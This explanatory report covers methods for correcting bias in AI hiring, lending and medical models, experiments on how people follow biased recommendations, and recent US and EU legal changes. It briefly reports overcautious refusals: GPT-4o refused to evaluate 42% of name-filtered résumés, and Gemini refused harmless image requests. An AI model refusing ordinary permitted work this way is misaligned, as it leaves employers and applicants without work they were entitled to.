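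The résumés also described men and women differently, with words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers used the same descriptions for both, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models tested as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one tested as the senior expert. An employer that uses a model for both interviews and pay would need to test both, because a correction that lowers women's interview rates to match men's would not fix a pay gap against women.

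Some researchers look inside the model for bias that its decisions do not reveal. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found a direction in three small models that tracks how expert the user appears to be. Pushing Gemma-2-2B's activations along it raised the hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 25%, so the direction can affect decisions. They report that a person's stated race, gender or income shifted activations along this direction, often without visibly changing the model's answers. However, the differences by race and gender were not significant, according to the caption of the paper's main chart. The evidence is clearest for income, which also affected how complex the answers were. As with the old embedding scores, an internal difference is a reason to test decisions more thoroughly but does not show that they are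 unfair.

### Removing names instead

Some employers may prefer to hide applicants' names. Hoffstedde and colleagues used an automatic filter to replace the names in the Japanese résumés with a placeholder. The filter caught every name, and replacing them removed nearly all of the gender gap. But GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the filtered résumés, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety rules. An employer that didn't notice the refusals could lose many applicants.

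This test favored the filter because the researchers had changed only the names. Real résumés contain other clues to race and ethnicity. Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps based on college affiliation alone, and *Beyond the Name* describes how models can infer ethnicity from subtle cultural details even after an employer removes the obvious ones. Hiding names is still a sensible first step for employers that cannot edit a model, but they need to check the remaining gap and count refusals.

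### Corrections in image generators

In July 2022, OpenAI changed its image generator DALL-E 2 to produce a wider range of people when a prompt, such as "a firefighter", describes a person without stating race or gender. It reported that users in an internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. This is evidence that the images looked more varied, but it does not show whether they matched the real makeup of any occupation or whether the change suited every kind of prompt.

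In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people after users asked for German soldiers from the Nazi era and received images of people of several races. Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. It also said the model had become too cautious over time and refused some harmless requests.

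Google described these causes but did not publish error rates, so it is unclear how often either problem occurred. Developers can easily miss the first problem if they test only prompts such as "a doctor" or "a person walking a dog", where variety is usually appropriate. They also need to test historical and other specific prompts for which a diverse image would be wrong, and to count refusals.

### Bias in real ChatGPT conversations

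In a study published in October 2024, OpenAI took requests from real users and compared ChatGPT's answers to the same request when the user's name suggested a different gender or race. It used another language model to check the answers for harmful stereotypes, so that people would not have to read private conversations. Names led to a harmful stereotype in less than 0.1% of cases overall, but the rate reached about 1% for some kinds of task in older models. Open-ended requests, such as writing a story, were the most likely to produce harmful stereotypes.

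Because this study used real requests, it is stronger evidence about everyday chatting than any test with invented prompts. But it measures how ChatGPT treats the person it is talking to, not how it judges other people. ChatGPT might give a recruiter equally good answers whatever the recruiter's name is, yet score the applicants unequally. A rate below 0.1% can also mean many harmful answers when a product has hundreds of millions of users.

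Companies also report bias tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which gives a model a short passage and a question that invites a stereotype. For example, the passage might mention an older man and a younger man, and the question might be which of them is bad with computers. If the passage doesn't contain the answer, the model should respond that it cannot tell. A good result shows that the model avoids stereotypes in short questions, but models that treated groups equally in Karvonen and Marks's short prompts still showed large gaps between groups once the prompts described a real employer.

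## Does a corrected model lead to fairer decisions by the people who use it?

A corrected model sometimes leads to fairer decisions, but the people using it can weaken or undo the correction. In one experiment, a corrected ranking led people to choose more women, though a random order did almost as well. People also tend to follow biased recommendations, so human review is a weak safeguard when a correction fails. Even if everyone follows a well-corrected model, later stages of the process can bring back the disparity between groups, and the decisions can leave the group the correction was meant to help worse off over time.

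### Fair stages can form an unfair process

Developers usually test one model at a time, but a job applicant may have to pass a résumé screen, an interview and a background check. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that components that are fair on their own can combine into an unfair system.

Suppose an employer has two stages, a résumé screen and an interview, and each would pass 75% of group A and 75% of group B. Everyone in group B has a 75% chance at each stage. In group A, half the people are certain to pass and the other half have a 50% chance. If the two stages decide independently, the results are:

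| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a single stage | 75% | 75% |
| Pass both stages | 62.5% | 56.25% |
| Pass at least one of the two | 87.5% | 93.75% |

Each stage satisfies demographic parity, but the whole process favors group A by about 6 points. The reason is that

share passing both stages = (average chance)² + variance of the chances within the group.

The groups have the same average chance, but the chances vary more in group A. A test of either stage alone would miss this.

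The last row is Dwork and Ilvento's own example of people who need only one success, such as students applying to two colleges. The gap favors group B, but individuals' chances are closer together. The largest difference between any two people falls from 50 points with one application to 25 points with two. Dwork and Ilvento therefore warn that group measures can be misleading for combined systems.

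Systems can also interfere with each other. In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, a job advertiser and a household goods advertiser compete for the same viewers. The household goods advertiser bids high for new mothers, so fewer women see the job ad. The job advertiser responds by raising its bids for all women until women and men see the ad equally often. It reaches many more women without children but still loses the auctions for new mothers. Dwork and Ilvento propose picking one advertiser at random for each viewer and letting only that advertiser decide whether to show its ad. This preserves the fairness of each advertiser's rule, but fewer ads appear overall.

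When many employers use the same model, an applicant rejected by one may also be rejected by the others. An applicant with a 50% chance at each of three independent employers has an 87.5% chance of passing at least one screen. If all three use the same model and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 50%. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) reports that 90% of US employers use AI screening, mostly from the same few vendors. It also describes a study of 3.4 million people that found worrying patterns in how these systems reject candidates.

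### Does a fairer ranking change whom employers choose?

LinkedIn's experiment did not show whether its corrected lists changed whom recruiters chose. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) tested this with the same reordering method in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*. They recruited 1,079 online workers to act as employers and showed them real profiles from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. Each participant saw three lists, for moving help, event staffing and shopping. Each list had seven men and three women, and participants picked four people from it in order of preference.

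The researchers randomly assigned participants to TaskRabbit's original order, a random order or the corrected order, which put the women in second, fourth and sixth place. Women made up 30% of the candidates, and the table shows their share of the choices.

| | Original order | Random order | Corrected order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, first choice | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Event staffing, first choice | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
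| Shopping, first choice | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Moving, all four choices | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing, all four choices | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping, all four choices | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

The correction clearly helped women become the first choice, which matters most when an employer hires one person. Across four choices, it raised women's share by only 2.5 to 5.2 percentage points, and that share was less than 2 points higher than with a random order. Much of the benefit therefore came from removing the original order.

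The effect also depended on the women's records. In one list, the women had records similar to the men's but held the bottom three places. For moving jobs, the correction raised their share of the four choices from 11.9% to 21.6%. In another list, the women had completed far fewer tasks than most of the men, and their share rose only from 16.5% to 18.4%. In the third, the women's records were at least as good as the men's, and participants already chose them often. For event staffing, their share fell slightly, from 49.2% to 46.9%.

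To test whether participants held stereotypes about the jobs, the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else. Under the corrected order, the three men given the women's records received 30.9% of the choices for moving jobs, compared with 28.5% for the women before the swap. For event staffing, the men received 27.6%, compared with 32.4% for the women. Sühr and colleagues conclude that a persistent gender preference weakens the correction. In their averages, however, women gained the most in moving jobs, although their share there was still the smallest.

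The participants were not hiring anyone, and the researchers told them that the ranking algorithm had seen candidates' full résumés. This may have made them trust the order more than real employers would. But all ten candidates fitted on one page. On a platform with hundreds of candidates, employers might not see those near the bottom, so correcting the ranking could matter more.

### How closely do people follow biased recommendations?

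Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested what happens when the AI favors a racial group. They asked 528 online participants to screen résumés for 16 occupations, half with high pay and status and half with low. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men for the next stage. Two qualified candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. In every remaining round, participants therefore chose two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

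The recommendations were simulated. For moderate bias, the researchers copied the average preferences of three real language models or reversed them. For severe bias, the AI recommended everyone from one group and no one from the other. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| Recommendations | How often the AI favored White candidates | How often participants favored White candidates |
|---|---|---|
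| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices were biased to almost the same degree. When the bias was severe, their choices were only slightly less biased than the recommendations. The results for low-status jobs were similar. Balanced recommendations led to balanced choices, which is encouraging for corrections that work, but reviewers are likely to pass on any bias that a correction fails to remove.

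Little reduced this effect. Some participants took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations, before they screened résumés. This appeared to raise their selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes by up to 13%, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. Hiring experience and familiarity with AI made no clear difference. The AI's recommendations influenced even participants who rated them as poor. When the AI was severely biased against White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6 percentage points less likely to favor White candidates than without AI.

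Wilson and colleagues' design probably exaggerates how much people defer to AI. They made the four qualified candidates about equally good, so participants had little reason to reject a recommendation and could use it to break a tie. Real recruiters may also know the job better and have more to lose from a bad choice.

### Is human review a safeguard?

Lawmakers often rely on human review to catch unfair decisions. *Better Together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, explains that the act's human oversight rules are meant mainly to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

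*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had performed or repaid well.

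One group had no AI, another used a model that took gender and nationality into account, and a third used a "fair" model that did not. For the "fair" model, the researchers first tried standard bias-mitigation methods from a public toolkit, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time, so they removed both attributes from the data.

The researchers told the professionals which model they had, and warned those with the discriminatory model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Those professionals followed their model as often as others followed the fair one. Without AI, professionals favored women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the nationality gap. The discriminatory model, which favored men and Germans, led its users to favor men over women and to discriminate against Italians.

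The professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Their own preferences affected their choices just as much with AI as without it. They therefore let through some of the discriminatory model's bias and brought their own bias into decisions made with the fair model. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's policy design unit, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

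Participants in the American experiment followed the AI much more closely than the professionals in the European one, perhaps because their candidates were equally qualified and they had little time to decide. The applicants in the European experiment differed in education, income and interview scores, which gave the professionals reasons to disagree with the AI. How much people defer to a model seems to depend heavily on the task, so an organization cannot assume that its reviewers will behave like the participants in either study.

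The best field evidence is more favorable to human review. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, from April 2023 to July 2025. Its recruiters search a CV database for suitable people and contact them about a job. A model first recommends 100 candidates, but recruiters can skip the list. They do not see candidates' names, photos or gender.

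The researchers divided the share of women contacted by the share of men contacted, so 1 means parity. If recruiters had contacted only the model's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 when recruiters skipped the recommendations. When they looked at them, it was 0.85 overall, with 0.79 for the people they picked from the model's list and 0.88 for those they found afterwards through their own searches.

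Recruiters therefore made the model's selection more equal, mostly by adding people the model had not suggested. Whether seeing the recommendations made recruiters fairer is less clear, because they chose when to use them, partly based on the job's industry and how difficult the job seemed. For the jobs where they looked at the list, the model's top candidates were already slightly more balanced than usual, with a ratio of 0.71. The ratios also compare contacted candidates with everyone in the database, not just those qualified for each job, so a different mix of jobs could change the ratio.

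This model had no bias correction, and Jobindex does not know who was hired. The study shows that people can reduce a model's bias when they have time and can search for other candidates. A reviewer who can only approve or reject the model's suggestions cannot do this.

Reviewers also have trouble detecting a failed bias correction because they see one case at a time. If a model wrongly flags 12% of women and 10% of men, a reviewer who spots a mistaken flag can overturn it but can't tell from that case that the model wrongly flags women more often. Amsterdam's investigators handled individual flags, and the city found the reversed gap only when it compared results by group.

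### A fair decision can do harm later

A correction can also work as intended and still harm the group it is meant to help. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, showed this with a model of lending. A borrower who repays gains credit score points, and one who defaults loses them. The average change in a group's score is

Σ (share of the group with score x) × (share of them approved) × (expected change for a borrower with score x).

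In an invented example, repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 100. Group A has 100 people. Twenty of them have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. Their expected score changes from a loan are +35, +5 and −40 points, respectively. The lender makes money only on people with at least an 80% chance of repaying.

| Loans to group A | Who gets them | Average change across the group |
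|---|---|---|
| 20 | Everyone with a 90% chance | +7 points |
| 50 | Also everyone with a 70% chance | +8.5 points |
| 80 | Also 30 people with a 40% chance | −3.5 points |

Without a correction, the lender makes 20 loans to group A. Demographic parity would require it to approve both groups at the same rate. If group B is much larger and the lender profits from approving half of it, group A gets about 50 loans and does better than before. If the lender profits from approving 80% of group B, it will accept losses on group A rather than give up those profits, and group A's average score falls.

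Equal opportunity can cause the same kind of harm, and it can also lead the lender to approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would without a correction. Liu and colleagues found cases where demographic parity harmed the group and equal opportunity helped it, and cases where the reverse happened, so neither criterion is always safer.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- **Refusal has no effect on average.** In reality, a refused applicant may turn to a more expensive lender or miss a chance to build a credit history. If so, additional approvals do more good than the model suggests.
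- **The score means the same thing in both groups.** If the lender underestimates how often the disadvantaged group repays, a correction is more likely to help, because the lender was approving too few people to begin with.
- **The lender needs a higher chance of repayment than the borrower does.** This is why uncorrected lending never lowers the group's average score in the model.
- **Only one round of lending matters.** Over longer periods, changes in the economy could outweigh the effect of the loans.

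A lender cannot tell from equal approval rates whether the additional borrowers benefited. This does not mean that corrections usually harm people. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing approvals to improve the disadvantaged group's scores as much as possible within a limit on lost profit. In the example, a lender willing to accept a small loss would make 50 loans.

In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022), Weber, Metevier and colleagues present a classification algorithm that lets users limit the probability that it returns a model with unfair long-term effects. According to the survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), such methods estimate delayed effects from outcomes observed after earlier decisions. A lender would therefore have to track what happened to its borrowers as well as whom it approved.

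## Which published methods can organizations lawfully and practically use?

An organization that trains its own model can use most published methods, and those that change the data or the training are usually the easiest to defend in court. A firm that buys access to a model through an API can only change the inputs or how it uses the outputs. Using different decision thresholds for different groups did well in benchmark tests, but it is often unlawful in hiring and lending.

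### What each method requires

| Method | Access needed | When it needs people's group | Open to a firm that buys a model through an interface? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing, resampling or repairing labels | Training data and the ability to retrain | Training | No |
| Fairness constraint during training | Control of training | Training | No |
| Choosing the fairest of several accurate models | Several models to compare | Testing | Yes, by comparing products |
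| Editing activations | The model's internal calculations | Fitting the edit | No, only with a downloaded model |
| Group-specific thresholds | Scores | Every decision | Yes, if the vendor supplies scores |
| Reordering a ranked list | The ranking | Every decision | Yes |
| Anti-bias instruction | The prompt | Testing | Yes |
| Removing names and similar clues | The inputs | Testing | Yes |

Some vendors let customers train a model further on their own data, so those customers can use a few of the training methods. If a vendor returns only "accept" or "reject", without a score, customers can't adjust thresholds.

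Every method in the table needs group data at some stage, if only to check that the method worked. *Bias Mitigation Methods* (Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) notes that many organizations do not have this data. Some avoid the cost of collecting it, and others wrongly believe the law forbids using it for an audit.

### Why are group-specific thresholds hard to defend?

U.S. discrimination law recognizes two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms one group more without sufficient justification. Group-specific thresholds reduce disparate impact, but they can resemble disparate treatment because the threshold applied to a person depends on their group.

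In a hiring example from Waller and colleagues, ten men and ten women apply, and a model picks four of the men and two of the women for interviews. The women's selection rate is half the men's, well below the four-fifths threshold. After a correction, the model picks three of each, so one man has lost an interview and one woman has gained one because of their sex. Waller and colleagues consider post-processing especially risky because it often changes individual decisions according to a protected attribute.

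They describe US law as more tolerant of such preferences than UK law, but a federal statute restricts them in employment tests. In the 1980s, state job agencies ranked applicants on an aptitude test against other people of the same race. A Black applicant who beat 60% of Black applicants got the same reported score as a White applicant who beat 60% of White applicants. Congress banned this practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, under which employers may not "adjust the scores of, use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter" the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

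The phrase "different cutoff scores" describes the method of Hardt and colleagues almost exactly. An employer could argue that an AI résumé screen is not a "test", but it would still face an ordinary disparate-treatment claim from any applicant who missed the higher cutoff.

The ban does not cover age or disability. In 2004, the Supreme Court held that the federal age discrimination law does not stop employers from favoring older workers over younger ones, and federal disability law does not allow people without disabilities to claim reverse discrimination. A lower cutoff for older applicants is therefore easier to defend under federal law than a lower cutoff for women, although some states also protect younger workers.

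Methods that use group data only during training carry less legal risk. The finished model applies the same formula and cutoff to everyone, without using anyone's race or sex. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). It ruled against New Haven for throwing out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because almost no minority candidates would have been promoted. But it said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. In 2022 the legal scholar Pauline Kim argued that many ways of using race while building a model are therefore not disparate treatment.

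An opponent can still argue that a developer who chose a model for its racial results made a racial choice, even if the model never sees anyone's race. An employer has a better defense if it can point to a fault it fixed, such as a biased label or an irrelevant feature, than if it simply adjusted the model until the selection rates matched.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The usual legal reason to correct a hiring model is the risk of a disparate-impact claim, but the federal government has largely stopped bringing such claims. An executive order in April 2025 told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest priority, and that September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints. The Federal Trade Commission ended its own enforcement in August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce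 disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

The EEOC is also moving to withdraw some of the tools for finding disparities. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring. These appear to be the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report each year the sex and race of their workers in ten job categories. In July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) proposed dropping this requirement, arguing that the reports were unnecessary for enforcing the law and might promote discrimination (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). It voted 2–1 in December to end the reports (LAist, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966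 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). The reports covered employees, not applicants, so they could not be used to test whether a screening model was fair. But an employer that stops collecting data on sex and race will find it harder to test its models.

Disparate impact is still part of the employment statute. Congress added it in 1991, and only Congress can remove it. A rejected applicant can still sue after the EEOC closes a complaint, and states can enforce their own laws. Employers therefore still have a reason to look for unjustified gaps, but federal officials are now more likely to object to how an employer closes a gap than to the gap itself.

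### What lenders may collect and use

Lenders face tighter limits on data than employers do. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally may not ask applicants about their race, color, religion, national origin or sex. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, a guide from the bank regulator FDIC, lists exceptions, including data that a lender must collect for monitoring and data it collects for a "self-test" of its own compliance. Mortgage lenders must record race and sex, but a company that offers personal loans usually can only estimate them.

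Even a lender that has the data may not consider race or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014), which rules out group-specific approval thresholds. Special purpose credit programs used to be an important exception. They let a lender offer credit to a disadvantaged group on special terms if it had documented the need.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) narrowed that exception in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. In the same rule, the bureau also stopped recognizing disparate impact under the act. According to the National Consumer Law Center's critical analysis, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, for-profit lenders have practically lost the ability to run special purpose programs. In *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, the law firm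 Steptoe more cautiously describes the change as prohibiting or restricting programs that target customers by characteristics such as race, sex or religion.

Courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the act, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* points out. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group sued to overturn the rule, according to a statement from the plaintiffs' side, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It was the second such suit. The Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under it.

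New Jersey moved in the opposite direction in December 2025, when it adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule that covers employment, housing and home lending, including automated decision tools. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued in September 2026. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes the association's case. The association says a challenger can rely on census figures instead of the lender's own applicants and need not show that the gap is large. The lender must then prove that it had no less discriminatory way to reach its goal. The association argues that the surest way to comply is to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled when the suit was reported.

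The association's argument is strongest against thresholds set by race. It is weaker against removing a feature that adds little accuracy and excludes many Black applicants, because the lender's new model still applies the same rule to everyone.

### How a search for a less discriminatory model works

Lenders have a way to reduce a gap without using race in any individual decision. They look for a different model that predicts repayment about as well and rejects fewer people from the disadvantaged group:

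1. The lender measures how accurate its current model is and what share of each group it approves, using estimated race if it has no records.
2. It trains many alternatives. It may drop a feature, change the training settings or add a fairness penalty of the kind that in-processing methods use.
3. It tests every alternative on records that it did not use for training.
4. It discards the models that predict too poorly and, among the rest, looks for the one with the smallest gap.
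5. It puts that model into use with one threshold for all applicants and without race as an input.

In this invented example, the lender considers three alternatives and uses AUROC to compare how well the models rank borrowers.

| Model | AUROC | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.742 | 50% | 32% | 0.64 |
| Without the applicant's college | 0.740 | 49% | 37% | 0.76 |
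| With a mild fairness penalty | 0.735 | 48% | 41% | 0.85 |
| With a strong fairness penalty | 0.700 | 46% | 44% | 0.96 |

Few lenders would accept the last model. The choice among the others depends on how much accuracy the lender is willing to lose, and a lender unwilling to lose any has to keep its current model.

In January 2025 the CFPB reported that its examiners had applied open-source bias-mitigation tools to credit card lenders' scoring models and found alternative models that seemed to reduce disparities at similar accuracy. Lenders may still search for such alternatives, but the bureau no longer gives them a reason to because it has since abandoned disparate impact.

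### The dispute between Upstart and its monitor

The best-documented search of this kind took place at Upstart, a US company whose models help banks decide on personal loans. Its models used applicants' education as well as their credit history. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would apparently pay more for a loan than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. Upstart then agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, examine its lending as an independent monitor. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

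The monitor found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants substantially less often than White applicants. It then found alternative models that would have narrowed the gap. Upstart did not want to adopt a model that tested as less accurate than its own. The monitor replied that any accuracy score is an estimate, because a model will do somewhat better or worse on the next set of borrowers. It argued that a loss smaller than this normal variation should not rule out a fairer model. The two sides had not agreed when the monitor published its final report in March 2024.

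In the invented example, the answer to this question could affect many applicants. Suppose the current model's AUROC normally varies from 0.734 to 0.750. The model with the mild penalty scores 0.735, so it passes the monitor's test. Using this model, the lender would approve 4,100 of every 10,000 Black applicants instead of 3,200.

Upstart's argument also has some merit. Two models tested on the same borrowers tend to make many of the same mistakes, so a lender can often measure the difference between them more precisely than the accuracy of either one. A loss of accuracy can fall within the normal variation and still be real, and even a small one costs money across a large loan portfolio. A lender could settle the factual question by estimating the difference directly and converting it into expected financial losses, but how much it should pay for a smaller gap between groups is a question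 of law and policy.

Such a search requires access to the models and data, which the monitor could test only with Upstart's cooperation. A bank that only buys scores could compare two vendors' products on its own past applicants, but it could not train alternative models.

### Sensitive data under the EU's AI Act

European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age and nationality are not on the list, so organizations can usually test for bias on those grounds under the ordinary rules. The AI Act of 2024 gave a legal basis for using special-category data to detect and correct bias, but only to providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name.

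The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision in July 2026 with a new Article 4a. It extends the permission to providers of other AI systems and to deployers, the organizations that use a system. An employer that buys a recruitment model can therefore now use data on ethnic origin to test it, under these conditions:

- The use must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, must not be good enough.
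- The organization must limit re-use, apply strong security such as pseudonymization, and control and document who has access.
- No other party may receive or access the data.
- The organization must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records must explain why it needed the data.

Two of these conditions make bias harder to correct and monitor after launch. An employer that finds a gap apparently cannot send the underlying data to the vendor that would have to fix it, though the employer could report the gap's size. An organization that deletes the data after a correction will need to collect new data to check whether the gap has returned.

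The new article permits organizations other than providers of high-risk systems to look for bias but does not require them to. The duties for high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply in August 2026. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, they will now start on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Providers can already use the sensitive data to prepare.

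Another amendment may help firms that build on someone else's model. The supplier of a model used in a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. If a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose known limitations and allow access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such use. These rules give a company that builds a hiring tool on a general language model some leverage with the supplier, but they do not oblige the supplier to retrain the model.

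An organization that may lawfully process data about group membership still may not be allowed to use it to treat groups differently. In 1995, in a case from Bremen, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented. Two years later it accepted a similar rule because officials could make exceptions for individual men. A fixed threshold for each sex, applied by a computer, looks more like the rule the court rejected.

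### What practitioners say and use

Practitioners had described many of these obstacles before the recent legal changes. For a 2019 study, Kenneth Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 people who worked on machine-learning products and surveyed 267 more. Many had no data on individual users' race or sex, which most published methods required. Researchers also tended to adjust the algorithm and leave the dataset unchanged, while product teams often tried to collect better data first.

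Companies and researchers have since released free toolkits that package the published methods. In 2021 Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh compared six of them and found that each reflected its developers' idea of fairness, which might not match the user's. One participant in their study warned that some toolkits could lead an employer into illegal preferential treatment. Waller and colleagues, who include Lee, recommend that toolkits come with explanations of where their methods may be unlawful.

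Developers also stop maintaining many toolkits. Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, collected 62 open-source fairness tools and found that developers had updated only 32% of them within the past year. The active tools worked only with the programming languages Python and R, and those that could reduce bias did so mostly during training, which doesn't help a firm that buys a finished model. Update records do not show how many organizations use a tool, and a stable tool may need few changes. Still, a company that relies on an abandoned tool would have to fix any faults itself.

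*A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) reviewed 95 studies, rated most of the solutions low to medium in technological readiness, and found little industry involvement. Its search required the word "software", so it missed much of the machine-learning literature.

A wider review reached a similar result for language models and other AI systems. In *Bias Is a Math Problem, AI Bias Is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson examined 189 papers on bias from four leading research venues over ten years. Only 20 (10.6%) included advice on how to apply the findings in real systems. Releasing code or data did not count as advice. Of the 189 papers, 151 addressed gender and 57 addressed race or ethnicity, so a company concerned about race would find less research to draw on.

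These counts show how rarely researchers explain how to use their methods, not how rarely companies use them. Waller and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was still unclear whether any organization used them. LinkedIn, Google and Meta have deployed bias corrections, but each company designed its own for a system it controlled.

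## What validation would justify trusting a correction?

An organization has good reason to trust a correction if, during live use, the gap between groups stays below a preset limit and no group is unacceptably worse off than under the old process. Showing this takes several kinds of tests, some requiring thousands of people in each group. In a 2026 review of 16 healthcare studies, no correction had passed a full live test.

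### A sequence of tests

| Test | What a good result makes unlikely | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated splits of a benchmark | The method did well on one lucky split | The organization's own data may differ |
| The organization's own later records | The correction worked only in the period it was built on | Labels may be wrong, or missing for people the system did not select |
| Records from another site | The correction depends on one place's population or recording habits | A third site may differ again |
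| Silent trial on live cases | Data feeds are broken, or thresholds do not suit current cases | Staff may ignore or misuse the output |
| Randomized or staged launch with a comparison group | Something other than the correction changed the gap | Conditions may change after the trial |
| Independent audit and continued monitoring | The developer made or hid a mistake, or the gap returned unnoticed | Some groups may be too small to measure |

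*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes a similar sequence for AI that helps doctors choose heart drugs. Before the randomized trial, it adds a small study of how clinicians use the AI's output.

Testing a correction on repeated splits of the data can show that it works only some of the time. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested two corrections on synthetic patient records for 16 diseases. Group-specific thresholds narrowed the equalized odds gap in all 48 runs, but recalibrating each group's scores narrowed it in only 19. A developer who tried recalibration once could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

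For the second test, the developer sets the correction using earlier records and tries it on later ones, as Lamba and colleagues did with public services. The third test matters most to vendors and less to an organization that will use its model in only one place.

### How far published studies get

*Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* classed the evidence in 11 of its 16 studies as preliminary, typically because the researchers had used a single past dataset or simulated data. The other five reached "clinical validation", which usually means the method also worked on data from another hospital or population. None included a full live test with fairness monitored over time.

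Only two of those five studies dealt with demographic groups of patients. One corrected risk scores for heart disease and fractures using records of more than a million people, in groups of at least 5,000, but all the records came from one health organization. The other tested skin color in 1,758 images from three datasets. The remaining three dealt with differences in tissue staining, differences between hospitals, and ratings of surgeons.

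The review covers studies published up to October 2024, so newer work may go further. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched up to February 2026 for peer-reviewed studies of medical AI after development, with or without a correction. They found 18, only some of which monitored a system in live use.

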